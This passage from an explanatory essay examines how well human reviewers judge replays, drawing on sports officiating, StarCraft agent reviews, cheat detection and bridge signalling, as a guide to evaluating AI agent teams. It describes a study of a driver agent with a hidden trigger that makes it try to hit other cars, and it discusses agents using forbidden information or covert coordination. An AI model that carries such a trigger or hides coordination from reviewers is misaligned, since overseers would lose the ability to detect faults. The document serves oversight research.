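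The football coaches did look at the games differently from the other viewers. Their eyes came to rest about 3.1 times a second, compared with 2.4 times for people from other team sports and 2.7 for people from individual sports. Earlier research across many sports tended to find that experts' eyes made fewer and longer stops. The coaches also returned to the ball more often than people from other team sports, about 127 times per clip against 106. *The relationship between gaze behavior, expertise, and performance*, a 2019 review, describes rival theories of expert gaze, including that experts store and retrieve more of what they see and that they have learned to ignore what doesn't matter. Whichever theory is right, these coaches measured the games no better than the viewers from other team sports, despite looking at them differently.

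Experienced gymnastics coaches were also not significantly better than novices at detecting differences between two handsprings shown one after the other. Coaching experience is more clearly linked to how people interpret a game. When football coaches said their thoughts aloud while watching a recorded first half, the skilled ones assessed tactics and planned changes, while the less skilled ones mostly followed events. The skilled coaches also made better decisions at half-time. Expert raters may therefore be more useful for deciding what to do about a team of agents than for estimating how much ground it covers.

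### What coaches remember after a match

A rater who judges a long replay after it ends relies on her memory of it. Franks and Miller (1986) showed viewers one half of an international football match and then asked them 30 questions about it, five in each of six categories. The viewers answered 42 per cent correctly. Some accounts of the experiment give a figure of 30 per cent for international-level coaches. But Laird and Waters, who contacted the original author to reuse the questionnaire, describe the viewers in *Eyewitness Recollection of Sport Coaches* as third-year physical education students.

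Laird and Waters gave the same questionnaire to eight qualified coaches after 45 minutes of a recorded Scottish league match. The coaches could take notes while they watched, and they answered 59 per cent of the questions correctly.

| Questions about | Students | Qualified coaches |
|---|---|---|
| Shots | 55% | 95% |
| Passing | 27% | 70% |
| Set pieces (such as free kicks) | 71% | 60% |
| Goalkeeper contact | 33% | 60% |
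| Crosses | 32% | 37.5% |
| Possession | 35% | 32.5% |
| All questions | 42% | 59% |

Laird and Waters attribute the difference to the coaches' familiarity with football, but the two groups watched different matches and the coaches had notes. The coaches' own results don't fit the explanation well either, since the three with only one year's experience averaged 71 per cent and the other five averaged 52. With eight people this could be chance, or, as Laird and Waters suggest, the new coaches may have remembered what their recent courses had told them to look for.

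Coaches with far more experience have done worse on a harder task. In *The observational analysis of elite coaches within youth soccer*, Nicholls and Worsfold tested six coaches with more than 12 years in elite youth football. Each watched eight full matches and afterwards reported how many passes, shots, tackles, headers and dribbles each of ten players had made, and how many had succeeded. They too could take notes. An analyst who could pause and rewind counted an average of 558 actions per match, and the coaches' totals came to 38.8 per cent of that.

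The percentage compares totals, so it doesn't measure how many individual actions the coaches recalled correctly. A coach who forgot one tackle and imagined another would have the same total as one who made neither mistake. The percentage is also weak evidence of what the coaches saw, because nobody could be expected to keep count of 558 actions for ten players. The kinds of action they left out are more informative. Their totals covered 76 per cent of shots, which happened about ten times a match, but only 35 per cent of short passes, which happened about 247 times.

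The coaches also reported 54 per cent of the failures but only 34 per cent of the successes, which made the players look less successful than they were. Failures made up 23 per cent of the actions on the video and 33 per cent of those in the coaches' reports. A rater who remembers collisions in a warehouse better than smooth crossings will overestimate the collision rate in the same way, even if every collision she reports took place.

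Training can improve this kind of memory. Miller (1989), in *Observational accuracy in sport*, tested 36 football coaches on 15 minutes of video. On average, they recalled no more than 40 per cent of the information about how goals came about, and no more than 20 per cent about the events that led to shots or missed chances. Three groups then watched the same excerpts from professional matches. One group had instructions that directed them to the critical events, another answered the original questionnaire, and the third planned a training session. The group with instructions improved most, and since the footage was the same for all three, the instructions must have made the difference.

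Pausing to note each event, which a rater should do anyway to avoid missing a second fault, would prevent much of this forgetting.

### Where the viewer stands

Professional officials with years of practice at one narrow judgment still make errors that depend on where they are standing. In football, an attacker is offside if he is closer to the goal line than the last defender, not counting the goalkeeper, when a teammate passes the ball to him. An assistant referee on the touchline has to compare the two players' positions at that instant. *Errors in judging 'offside' in football* (Oudejans, Verheijen and colleagues, 2000) argued that assistant referees' mistakes probably come from their angle of view, because they often stand beyond the last defender instead of level with him. The Irish Times reported that professional assistant referees in the experiment made 40 errors in 200 offside situations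 played out by elite youth teams.

Suppose the assistant referee is one metre closer to the goal line than the last defender, who is 30 metres away across the pitch. An attacker who is level with the defender but ten metres farther from the assistant will look about 33 centimetres offside. An attacker who is ten metres closer to the assistant than the defender could be about 33 centimetres offside and still look level. Practice at looking would not correct this error, but an assistant who knew about it could try to allow for it.

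Helsen, Gilis and Weston doubted that viewing angle explained most real mistakes. At the 2002 World Cup, assistant referees got 26 per cent of 337 offside judgements wrong. On average, they were 0.77 metres ahead of the offside line when they were wrong and 0.81 metres ahead when they were right, so they were not in worse positions when they made errors. A poor viewing angle should also produce both wrong flags and missed offsides, but 87 per cent of the errors were flags against onside players.

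The rival explanation is the flash-lag effect, in which people see a moving object as farther along its path than it was at the moment of a sudden event. If an attacker is sprinting towards goal when his teammate kicks the ball, he looks farther forward than he is, and the assistant referee wrongly flags him offside. Researchers counted every case at the 2006 World Cup with an attacker within two metres of the second-last defender, and found 17 wrong flags and nine missed offsides. The errors were still lopsided, but less so. Oudejans and two colleagues criticised the 2002 analysis, and Helsen's group replied in *Helsen, Gilis, and Weston (2006) do not err in questioning the optical error hypothesis*. The full title questions that hypothesis "as the only major account", which leaves room for both explanations.

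Watching from farther away can improve a viewer's judgment. *Evaluating erroneous offside calls in soccer* reports that, over a full season of Germany's first division, assistant referees made fewer errors when they were farther from the action. From a distance, the players take up a smaller angle of the assistant's view, so the assistant doesn't have to spread attention as widely. A rater comparing two robots that are far apart might do better with the camera pulled back, as long as she can still see what each is doing.

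Video doesn't remove these errors. In The Conversation, a researcher describes an experiment in which people watching video placed the moment of the kick 132 milliseconds too late on average. An attacker running at eight metres per second covers about a metre in that time. Viewers judged offside more accurately when the camera was in line with the players or behind the goal than when it was at 45 degrees. Many agent replays use a similarly angled camera because it makes the arena look attractive. The simulator's log has exact positions and times, so nobody needs to judge by eye whether a robot entered a doorway before its teammate had left it.

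### Slow motion and judged intent

Slow motion makes fast movements easier to inspect, but it may also make them look more intentional. *Slow Motion Increased Perceived Intent* reports four experiments in which 1,610 people watched footage of a real murder or of violent contact in American football. Those who saw the action in slow motion were more likely to think it intentional. Chicago Booth Review's *CBR Briefing #64* describes a simulation based on the viewers' judgements of the murder footage. Out of 1,000 simulated juries, 39 agreed unanimously that the gunman meant to kill when the footage was shown at normal speed, compared with 150 when it was shown in slow motion.

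The people in those experiments were not trained to judge such incidents, so Spitz, Moors and colleagues tested 88 elite football referees from five European countries in *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* (2018). Each referee judged 60 tackles from international matches, half at normal speed and half at quarter speed, choosing no card, a yellow card or a red card for each. Two former international referees and the chief refereeing officer of UEFA, European football's governing body, had agreed on reference decisions. The referees gave harsher punishments when they watched in slow motion, such as a red card where the reference decision was yellow.

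Mather and Breivik (2020) point out in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?* that accuracy in that experiment did not differ between the two speeds. In the terms used earlier for scoring raters, slow motion seems to have lowered the referees' criterion for a severe punishment without changing how well they distinguished more serious tackles from less serious ones.

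Their own experiment did not find the same bias. They showed 60 incidents from foreign leagues to 80 of the 100 officials who handle the top two English divisions. The officials watched two clips of each incident and judged how heavy the contact was, whether it was deliberate and what punishment it deserved. They called the contact deliberate 54 per cent of the time when both clips were in slow motion and 56 per cent when both were at normal speed, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

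Slow motion made incidents that had earned a red card on the pitch look more serious to the officials, and those that had earned a yellow card look less serious. Mather and Breivik conclude that slow motion made these two kinds of offence easier to tell apart. But ordinary fouls also tended to look worse in slow motion, which would bring them closer to yellow-card offences. It is therefore unclear whether slow motion improved the officials' judgement overall.

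The two experiments with referees differed in a way that might explain their results. Spitz and colleagues showed the same action at both speeds, so the slow clips lasted about 12 seconds and the normal ones about three. Mather and Breivik made every clip six seconds long, so their slow clips showed only 1.5 seconds of action, centred on the contact, and left out most of the build-up. Mather and Breivik's officials also saw each incident twice, while Spitz's referees saw it once.

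One theory of the bias is that slow motion makes a player seem to have had more time to decide. According to *Time and video speed perception*, viewers could work out the original duration by multiplying the clip's length by its playback speed, but it is unclear whether they do anything like this in their heads. An on-screen clock showing simulated time would make the calculation unnecessary.

The rules for football's video referees recommend slow motion for facts, such as where contact occurred, and normal speed for judging how intense a foul was. Something similar would suit agent replays. A rater could use slow motion to see whether the robot let go of the box before its teammate took hold, then return to normal speed to decide whether the hand-over looked planned. The order of the two speeds is unlikely to matter much. Officials who saw slow motion first judged the contact heavier than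 those who saw it last, but the two groups judged intent and punishment about the same. If raters' verdicts will be compared, the raters should all watch at the same speeds, because differences in playback speed could otherwise cause differences in criterion.

Even at normal speed, a rater's impression of an agent's intent is harder to check than a referee's impression of a footballer's. The footballer, unlike the agent, can say what he was trying to do, though people may not believe him.

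### Experts and unfamiliar play

The evaluation of TacticAI (2024), a system Google DeepMind developed with Liverpool Football Club, tested more directly how experts judge play designed by a machine. The system suggests changes to where players stand and how they move at a corner kick. Five experts at the club (three data scientists, a video analyst and a coaching assistant) assessed real and generated set-ups. They couldn't reliably tell them apart, and they favoured the system's suggestions over the existing tactics 90 per cent of the time.

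This result reflects how the corners looked to five people, not how many goals they produced. The generated set-ups were also close to what the experts knew. The system had learned from real corners and worked by adjusting them, so it was unlikely to propose anything a football analyst would find bizarre. Agents that learn by playing against one another, like the hide-and-seek teams, are not limited in this way.

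An expert could misjudge strange play even if she recognises familiar play as well as ever. Suppose she reports whatever looks unfamiliar as a fault. This works well with human players, because good players mostly do familiar things. Now suppose she watches agents that make just as many faults, but half of their sound plays are also unlike anything she has seen. The figures below are invented to show the effect.

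| | Human players | Unfamiliar agents |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty plays she reports | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Sound plays she reports | 4 of 90 | 45 of 90 |
| Precision | 67% | 15% |
| d′ | 2.5 | 0.8 |

She finds as many faults as before, but most of her reports are now wrong. If she notices this and becomes more cautious, so that she again wrongly reports only four sound plays, she will catch about two of the ten faults. Either way, her experience helps her much less. She may be slow to notice her errors, because the agents' moves look as wrong to her as a human player's mistakes did.

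In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, which AlphaGo won, it placed a stone where professionals hardly ever would. By the program's estimate, a human player would have chosen the move about once in 10,000 times. Professional commentators found it strange, and one at first thought it was a mistake. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to an earlier version of AlphaGo, came to call it beautiful.

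People remember AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol because it turned out well, so it can't show how often experts are wrong about strange moves. In the fourth game, Lee played a brilliant move, and AlphaGo replied with a series of moves that also looked like mistakes to the commentators. This time the commentators were right, and AlphaGo lost.

There is therefore fairly good evidence that expertise helps less with unfamiliar play, at least for memory, where the chess experiments measured the loss. The evidence that expertise makes people judge such play worse than novices do is weaker. The students who mistook simulated crowds for real ones had a lifetime's experience of walking among people, but nobody compared them with viewers who lacked it. A proper test would ask experts and novices to find the same planted faults in two sets of replays, one from agents trained to imitate people and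 one from agents that had learned only from each other. If expertise misleads, novices should find more faults than experts in the second set.

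## Finding faults in replays of game-playing agents

*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment at Oregon State University that is closer to a real replay review than the work on X-rays or football, because participants inspected a learned agent with ten faults that the researchers already knew about. The 65 participants had played strategy games for at least ten hours but had never taken a class in AI. The researchers assigned 33 of them by coin toss to follow a structured review, while the other 32 inspected the same material in their own way. The average hit rate was 23.3 per cent in the structured group and 8.0 per cent in the other group.

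### What the reviewers had to find

The agent played a simplified version of StarCraft II, a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time. The map had two separate lanes, and each of the two computer players had a base at its end of each lane. In each round, a player could buy buildings that kept producing soldiers, who marched and fought without further orders. A player won by destroying either enemy base. If all four bases survived 40 rounds, the player with the weakest base lost.

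The agent chose its purchases by looking ahead. It ranked the possible purchases, kept the best 20 and paired each with ten likely replies by the opponent. A neural network predicted the battlefield that would follow from each pair. The agent then repeated this for one more round with fewer options, and a second network estimated the agent's chance of winning from each final position. The agent picked the purchase that gave it the highest estimated chance of winning if the opponent replied as well as possible.

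Participants saw part of this calculation as a branching diagram covering five of the 20 purchases. The diagram contained the ten faults. Some were impossible predictions, such as a damaged base regaining health, which the rules don't allow. Others were implausible estimates. At one point, the agent put its chance of winning at over 99 per cent if it bought one marine (a cheap soldier) and at 0.1 per cent if it bought two.

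### The steps of the review

The US Army devised the after-action review in the mid-1970s to help soldiers discuss training exercises. *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) adapts it for one person assessing an agent. A facilitator first explains the rules and the agent's objective. For each batch of decisions, the reviewer then answers four questions: what should happen, what did happen, why, and what she would change. At the end, she writes down what she learned about the agent as a whole.

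In the 2022 experiment, all participants watched a sped-up replay that stopped at rounds 8 and 15. They had five faults to find at each stop.

| Stage | Structured group | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| Before the next round | Predict what the agent will buy | The same |
| After watching it | Say what the agent did, why, and what they would change | Say what the agent did |
| Searching the diagram | Finish one row before starting another | Move around freely |
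| Reporting a problem | Mark the place, then say what is wrong, why, and what they would change, with a label if they like | Mark the place and describe the problem |

Both groups made predictions, so the comparison can't show whether predicting helps. The structured group's other steps were tested together, and any of them could have made the difference. That group also spent significantly longer at both stops. The extra time may explain some of its success, though a structured review may work partly by getting people to look for longer.

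### What the scores mean

A participant could earn one point for marking the right place and up to one more for describing the fault correctly, which made 20 points in all. Khanna and colleagues calculated:

hit rate = points earned ÷ 20

precision = points earned ÷ (2 × number of reports)

Matching a report to a known fault took some judgement. Two researchers independently scored a fifth of the data and agreed on 80.6 per cent of the codes that at least one of them assigned.

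| | Structured group | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of reports | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Hit rate | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Precision | 17.9% | 11.6% |

The structured group reported about twice as many problems and earned about three times as many points. If its members had only become more willing to report problems, their precision would normally have fallen, so they probably got better at recognising faults. Nobody can calculate d′, because the test had no separate set of cases without faults. The precision figures are also slightly low, because a participant who reported the same fault twice earned nothing for the second report.

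The paper's summary overstates the difference when it describes the structured group as "almost six times as likely" to find any particular fault, because the figure is a ratio of odds. Someone with a 10 per cent chance of finding a fault has odds of 1 to 9. Six times those odds is 6 to 9, or a 40 per cent chance, which is four times the original chance. The average hit rates differ by a factor of about three.

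The structured group didn't report a significantly heavier workload, although 14 of the 65 participants didn't fill in that questionnaire. Within the group, people whose labels mentioned arithmetic, AI concepts or game concepts tended to score higher, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.54. Writing such labels may have helped them see patterns, or better reviewers may have written better labels. Some were in effect checking the agent's arithmetic, including one participant who counted nine marines in a prediction whose battlefield showed six.

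### Why a real review could go worse

All ten faults had occurred naturally, but some were so subtle that people in pilot sessions rarely located them, so the researchers exaggerated nine of the ten. In one case, they edited the diagram to show a prediction of 21 marines in a lane where there could be at most four. The fault they left unchanged was a prediction with one marine fewer than two others that should have matched it, and nobody in the unstructured group found it. That is weak evidence because it comes from only one fault, and the researchers saw no sign that larger exaggerations were easier to find. Still, the pilot sessions suggest that hit rates would have been lower if all the faults had kept their natural size.

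The participants also knew that the agent would lose and that their job was to find problems. A rater checking a routine batch of replays has neither clue, and if faults are rare, she will probably become more reluctant to report them.

Other conditions made the task harder than necessary. Sessions lasted two hours, with at most 40 minutes at each stop, and the researchers refused to say what counted as a problem. A trained engineer with more time might do much better.

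The larger difficulty for anyone reviewing a team is that the faults were in one agent's predictions. The replay showed only what the agent bought and how the fighting went, so no one could have found the faults from the video alone. The agent also had no teammate. The experiment is good evidence for reviewing an agent's reasoning in a fixed order, but its hit rates can't be applied to spotting coordination failures in a replay.

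### How viewers work through a long replay

*Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents* (Penney, Dodge and colleagues, 2017) studied how people view a replay. Ten pairs of students, who had played StarCraft for an average of 140 hours, reviewed a 16-minute replay of the full game of StarCraft II and wrote down every decision they thought critical to the outcome. The researchers told them that one player was an AI with some flaws, although both players were human professionals. Most of the students believed this. One said of the supposed AI that "he must have been programmed to spam" (to repeat an action many times). Because of this deception, the study is evidence of how people search a replay, but not of how well they judge an agent.

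The pairs took 34 minutes on average, about twice the length of the replay, with a range of 21 to 61 minutes. Three pairs never rewound, while the slowest pair rewound so often that the researchers recorded "Lots" instead of a number. Another pair rewound 12 times, but nine of those were only to find a time the researchers had asked for.

The pairs broadly agreed on which kinds of decision mattered. Of the 228 decisions they wrote down, 85 per cent concerned fighting or building. They agreed much less on how many were worth noting. One pair listed 28 decisions about fighting, while two others listed four each. The difference may reflect how the pairs chose what to list as much as what they saw.

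Eight of the ten pairs thought that opening a new base, which brings in more money for soldiers, was critical. Players opened eight new bases, and the replay file's log recorded when. Counting each note as one new base, those eight pairs caught 51 of a possible 64, or 80 per cent. That is high compared with the diagram experiment, but the viewers understood these events well and had already decided they were important.

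Pairs that watched for longer did not always find more faults. The only pair to find all eight took 55 minutes, but the slowest pair found six, and two pairs that finished in under 21 minutes found seven each.

Penney and colleagues traced nine of the missed bases to something else that had drawn the viewers' attention. In eight of those cases, it was a fight or soldiers who seemed about to fight. Viewers also overlooked scouting (sending a unit to see what the enemy is doing). They noted it in the first half of the replay but almost stopped once the fighting began, although the players kept scouting throughout. The people who missed the gorilla had been told to count basketball passes, but no one had told these viewers to concentrate on the fights. Some viewers even missed a new base 90 seconds into the game, when there were only 13 objects to look at.

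A collision between two robots could similarly keep viewers from noticing that a third has stopped working. Penney and colleagues suggest letting viewers keep a list of things to come back to, which helped people find errors in spreadsheets. For events as well defined as a new base, taking the times from the log and showing them on the replay's timeline would be simpler.

### What professional commentators attend to

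Many of the same researchers studied professional StarCraft commentators in *How the Experts Do It* (Dodge, Penney and colleagues, 2017). They analysed ten tournament games with 16 commentators and sorted 1,024 of their explanations by the question each one answered. The table compares these questions with the ones the students asked each other. The commentators' column adds to more than 100 per cent because one explanation could answer several questions.

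| Question | Students' questions | Commentators' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| What is happening? | 73% | 58% |
| What could happen? | 8% | 37% |
| How should one play? | 4% | 23% |
| How good was that move? | 4% | 11% |
| Why did the player do that, or not do it? | 10% | 3% |

Two pairs of students asked 140 of the 202 questions, so the first column mostly describes those two pairs. The commentators were talking live and may not have had time to work out reasons. But the students could pause whenever they liked, and only about one in ten of their questions asked "why". About half of those "why" questions followed something unexpected.

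Raters who ask for reasons only when a move surprises them could miss faults, because they won't examine a bad decision that looks ordinary. The structured review made people ask "why" at every stop, which may be part of the reason it helped.

The commentators almost always kept an on-screen list of what each player was building. When a fight was about to start, they often opened a list of the soldiers on each side, and afterwards they sometimes checked the losses. They switched the display 36 times to show only what one player could see, and 29 of those switches were to judge what that player had learned from scouting.

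Replay raters would benefit from the same switch. A rater who sees the whole arena from above can tell that a corridor is blocked, but a robot that drives into it may have had no way to get that information. If the rater can switch to each robot's own view, she can distinguish a bad decision from missing information and check whether a teammate saw the obstruction but failed to report it.

Even these professionals missed large events. One pair had the camera on a fight at one base while a second fight destroyed another base. They noticed only later that the second base was gone and had to work out what had happened.

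Experienced players' judgments of which agents are good can also differ from competition results. Dodge and colleagues describe a study in which 20 experienced players played against StarCraft programs and rated their skill. The players' ranking differed from the programs' win rates in competition, partly because the players gave more weight to good decision-making. But the programs had competed only against other programs, and some that did well were less effective against people. The right ranking therefore depends on whether the agent will play against programs or people.

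### Asking for the relevant clips

A reviewer can use a program to find the moments she wants to see instead of watching everything. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Avni and Amir, 2023) presents a tool that does this for a simulated car on a motorway. The user chooses from menus how a clip should start, how it should end and what should happen in between, and the tool searches recorded driving for matches.

The tool turns these choices into temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. If s describes the start, e the end and c a condition that must hold until the end, the query is:

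(s ∧ c) ∧ X(c U e)

Here ∧ means "and", X means "from the next moment" and U means "until". If s is "in lane 1", c is "behind another car" and e is "in lane 4", the tool looks for clips in which the car gets from lane 1 to lane 4 and stays behind another car on the way.

Forty people without training in AI tried to match queries to clips and descriptions, and about 90 per cent answered correctly on four of the six questions. Most errors came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from misunderstanding the condition in the middle.

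A second study tested whether the tool helped people diagnose a fault. The researchers made a faulty driver by combining two agents. The first drove normally until a particular situation arose, and then the second took over and behaved differently. Thirteen people who had taken a course in AI or machine learning had to work out what triggered the change. Eight used the query tool, and the other five could browse 40 clips that a program called HIGHLIGHTS had selected as important.

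In the first task, participants chose the trigger from four possibilities. Those with the query tool could call up clips of each one, and all eight chose correctly. The others had to wait for a possible trigger to appear, and they mostly chose the one they had seen most often.

In the second task, participants watched two clips of a car that began trying to hit other cars, guessed what triggered this, and then tested their guess. Six of the eight people with the query tool changed their minds after seeing more clips. Four of those six improved their answer, and none made it worse. Three of the five people with HIGHLIGHTS gave up a correct guess for a vaguer one that was only partly right.

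Thirteen people are too few for a reliable comparison, and the researchers had told everyone what the fault in the second task was. The study therefore tested whether people could explain a fault rather than notice one. A menu is also limited to the questions its designers thought of. People in the first study wanted to ask about the car's speed and its distance from other cars, but the menus didn't include those questions.

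Queries also make it easy to collect evidence for a wrong idea. Suppose the fault appears only when the car is in lane 2 with another car directly above it on the screen. A reviewer who suspects lane 2 alone will find clips that seem to confirm her idea. She also needs to ask for clips of lane 2 with no car above. One user of the tool became more confident in an answer that was only partly correct, which Amitai and colleagues attributed to confirmation bias.

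The same method could work for teams if the menus described two agents at once. A rater could then search for every clip where one robot waits at a door while its partner holds the box it needs. If she found none, she would know only that the situation hadn't occurred in the recorded episodes.

### Blaming the wrong agent

The car in the query study drove alone and the StarCraft players were opponents, so nobody had to decide which of two teammates had caused a failure. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) comes closer to that situation, with a naval game in which each of 26 players had two AI advisers. Players divided five aircraft between defending an aircraft carrier and attacking the enemy's. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, one adviser recommended how many aircraft to send to defend and the other how many to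 send to attack, and the player had 30 seconds to decide. A running score was on screen, but it didn't show which earlier decision had helped or hurt.

The timing of the defence affected the result most. Players scored best when they waited after enemy aircraft arrived and then sent defenders a few at a time, whereas the defence adviser favoured sending several at once. Yet after a bad game, players often kept the same defence and switched from the early attack that the attack adviser recommended to a late one. They did this much less often after a good game. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players were blaming the wrong adviser.

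This conclusion is based on how people played. The researchers also asked after each game whether either adviser had given bad advice, but they did not analyse the answers for this paper. They consider it plausible that players may instead have delayed the attack to keep aircraft in reserve for defence. Players who reasoned that way would have correctly identified the defence as the problem but chosen a poor remedy.

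Parakh and Feigh also cite research on how people assign responsibility between themselves and an AI. People were more likely to share responsibility when things went well and to assign it to one party when things went badly. Raters who did the same with a team of agents would misjudge coordination failures, which by definition result from the choices of at least two agents. Including the question "Which agent was at fault?" on a rating form encourages the same mistake, so the form should let raters name a pair.

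The people in the naval game were also playing, whereas someone rating a replay has more time and can rewind. So none of these experiments directly measures how well people can judge teamwork among learned agents from a recording. But rewinding only helps a rater see what each agent did before the loss. To find out whether a different defence would have prevented the loss, someone has to rerun the game with that defence and the same attack.

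## Spotting cheats and exploits on video

Players of online shooting games have reviewed replays for years to catch cheating that others try to hide. The usual exploits are programs that aim a player's gun or show opponents through walls. In 2013 Valve, the company that makes Counter-Strike, introduced Overwatch, a system that let experienced players judge reported players. According to PC Gamer's *CS:GO community to regulate itself through "Overwatch"*, an investigator watched eight rounds of a replay, about ten minutes, and then chose a verdict. The verdict could lead to a temporary ban.

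### Four investigators and six cases

*XGUARDIAN*, a paper by Zhang, Sun and Qian for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, mainly describes a program that detects cheats from how a player's aim moves around the moment of each kill. The program also draws charts that point to the suspicious moments. The researchers tested four former Overwatch investigators on six Counter-Strike 2 cases to see whether the charts would lead reviewers to accuse innocent players.

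Each investigator judged three cases without the charts and three with them. When they had the charts, they looked at the marked moments first and then watched as much of the replay as they needed. After reaching a verdict, they compared it with the program's and could change their minds.

The investigators got 23 of the 24 decisions right. Their one mistake, made without the charts, was a false accusation against a skilled player. The table gives the average time the four investigators took.

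| Player under review | Without charts | With charts |
|---|---|---|
| Blatant cheat | 2 min 0 s | 1 min 0 s |
| Disguised cheat | 4 min 7 s | 1 min 39 s |
| Skilled player whom the program had wrongly flagged | 4 min 21 s | 3 min 10 s |

Across all cases, the average time fell from 3 minutes 30 seconds without charts to 1 minute 56 seconds with them. But all four investigators saw the same three cases with charts and a different three without, so the charts may have helped, or the cases shown with them may have been easier. Two game experts chose the cheats in each pair to be similar, but with only one case of each kind per condition, a single odd case could change the result. Individual times varied a lot. On the blatant cheats, one investigator went from 2 minutes 30 seconds without charts to 14 seconds with them, while another went from 37 seconds to 79.

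The study provides even less evidence about accuracy. The investigators were right 11 times out of 12 without the charts and 12 out of 12 with them, a difference of one answer. Only two of the six players were innocent, so the evidence on false alarms consists of eight decisions about those two people.

For one of those two players, the investigators saw charts from a program that had wrongly called him a cheat. All four overruled it, though two rated their confidence at only 3 out of 5, so the program may have made them slightly less sure. It is encouraging that they trusted their own judgement, but a reviewer who has seen the program be right many times in a row might be less willing to overrule it.

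### How reviewers decide

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024) designed an earlier detector, described in *Identify As A Human Does*, around three things they had seen human experts check. Experts watch the match from the suspect's point of view, look for abnormal statistics, and compare the suspect's understanding of the game with his shooting. A player who moves like a beginner but rarely misses is suspicious.

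Agents can show the same mismatch. If a warehouse robot drives clumsily but always heads for the shelf with the right box, it may be reading the box's position from data it shouldn't have. A rater who looked only at the deliveries would give it a good score.

Beginners and experienced players give different reasons for suspecting someone of cheating. Boldi and Rapp (2023), in *Is it Legit, To You?*, studied players of Call of Duty: Warzone for nine months through interviews, videos and their own matches. Beginners often had little more than a feeling that an opponent had killed them too easily. Experienced players knew how fast each weapon should kill and expected even an excellent player to miss sometimes. Streamers went through footage in slow motion to check whether a suspect's aim had jumped from one target to the next with no frames in between.

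One of the streamers' clues was that a suspect had ignored the markers his squad placed to show where enemies were, as if he already had better information. A reviewer who followed only his shooting would have missed this.

Boldi and Rapp conclude that skilled players can identify cheats correctly, but they did not check the accusations against known answers. Some accusations were wrong. One popular streamer reported an opponent while live and later had to concede that the opponent was honest. Players can also mistake a poor internet connection for a cheat, because it makes a character seem to jump from place to place. Sometimes a replay removes the suspicion. One player was sure he had been hidden when he died, until he watched the scene from his killer's point of view and saw that he had been in full view.

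Valve told its investigators to presume that the suspect was innocent. Esports Edition's *What should Overwatch investigators look for when they're reviewing a case?* adds that the suspect may be a much better player than the investigator and may play in unfamiliar ways. Both pieces of advice should make investigators require stronger evidence before they call someone a cheat. In *GAN-Aimbots*, Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki (2022) had people rate clips of blatant cheating. Three ordinary players called it cheating every time, but three experienced judges did so only 51 per cent of the time. The groups apparently differed in how much evidence they required, since the judges said that they wanted exceptionally clear evidence.

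### What conviction rates measure

PC Gamer's *Valve has 1,700 CPUs working non-stop to bust CS:GO cheaters* reports figures that Valve published in 2018. Valve's investigators convicted in 15 to 30 per cent of the cases players sent in, and in 80 to 95 per cent of the cases Valve's detection software, VACnet, picked.

The investigators need not have worked differently on the two kinds of case. Suppose investigators review 100 cases of each kind and, in both, convict 90 per cent of cheats and 5 per cent of honest players. These rates and the shares of cheats in the table are invented for illustration.

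| Source of the cases | Cheats among 100 cases | Convictions | Honest players convicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other players' reports | 20 | 22 | 4 |
| Software | 90 | 81.5 | 0.5 |

The same investigators produce both conviction rates. Their precision is 82 per cent on the first set and over 99 per cent on the second only because the players in the queue were different. Software that picks good cases therefore protects innocent players even if it doesn't improve the investigators' judgement.

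The 95 per cent conviction rate shows that the program predicts the investigators' verdicts well, but it doesn't prove that the program was right. John McDonald, the Valve programmer who presented the figures, said the program estimates how likely a human juror is to convict. It was trained on the investigators' verdicts, and the investigators then judged the cases it selected. If they all miss some kind of cheat, the program will learn to miss it too.

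Valve still trains the software this way. In August, *Valve Returns Overwatch to CS2* (Понікарчик, 2026) reported that selected players could review replays again, and that their verdicts would be used as training data without directly affecting the suspect. Valve had widened access to the review tool by October, according to *Traquer les tricheurs sur Counter-Strike 2* (Langumier, 2026).

PCGURU's *Még mindig nem CS:GO a CS2, de már az Overwatchot visszakaptuk* (2026) reports that the new version shows reviewers scenes the software finds suspicious instead of long stretches of a match. Reviewers answer four questions about these scenes, covering help with aiming, seeing through walls, automated jumping and signs that a program is playing. This should save a lot of time. The questions may also help reviewers notice cheats, since direct questions helped radiologists find the tumour that most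 of them had otherwise missed. But reviewers who see only the flagged scenes can't discover a cheat that the software overlooked, and the questions don't cover other kinds of cheating.

Some cheating also leaves no trace in the data the software reads. In their XGuardian paper, Zhang and colleagues admit that their detector can't catch a player who illegally shares information with teammates, because this doesn't change how that player aims. It can't assess players who get no kills either, such as those who only heal others. The researchers consider these gaps minor because most cheaters want to shoot better. The gaps are more serious for someone reviewing a team of agents, because much of coordination consists of passing information and helping teammates.

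### Secret signals at the bridge table

The best-known case of hidden coordination on video comes from contract bridge, a card game between two pairs of partners. Partners can't see each other's cards, and it is cheating for them to exchange information except through their bids and the cards they play. Their opponents are entitled to know what those bids and plays mean.

In August 2015 the Norwegian professional Boye Brogeland publicly accused Lotan Fisher and Ron Schwartz, a leading Israeli pair, of signalling to each other. They had been his teammates until that summer, and he had never spotted a signal. He became suspicious because unusual choices had worked out well too often in their past deals. Other players then went through free online videos of the 2014 European championships. Per-Ola Cullin, a Swedish player, noticed that one partner seemed to show the other which suit to play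 first by where he put the board (the tray that holds the cards) after the bidding. Fisher and Schwartz denied cheating, and the European Bridge League later banned them.

Soon afterwards Maaijke Mevius, a Dutch recreational player, watched videos of Fulvio Fantoni and Claudio Nunes, who had held the top two places in the world ranking. She noticed that they sometimes laid a card upright and sometimes sideways. She suspected that when one of them led a suit, an upright card meant he also held a high card in it, such as the ace, king or queen, and a sideways card meant he did not. She sent the idea to Brogeland. The American expert Kit Woolsey compared how the cards were placed with the hand records and found that the code fitted nearly every time.

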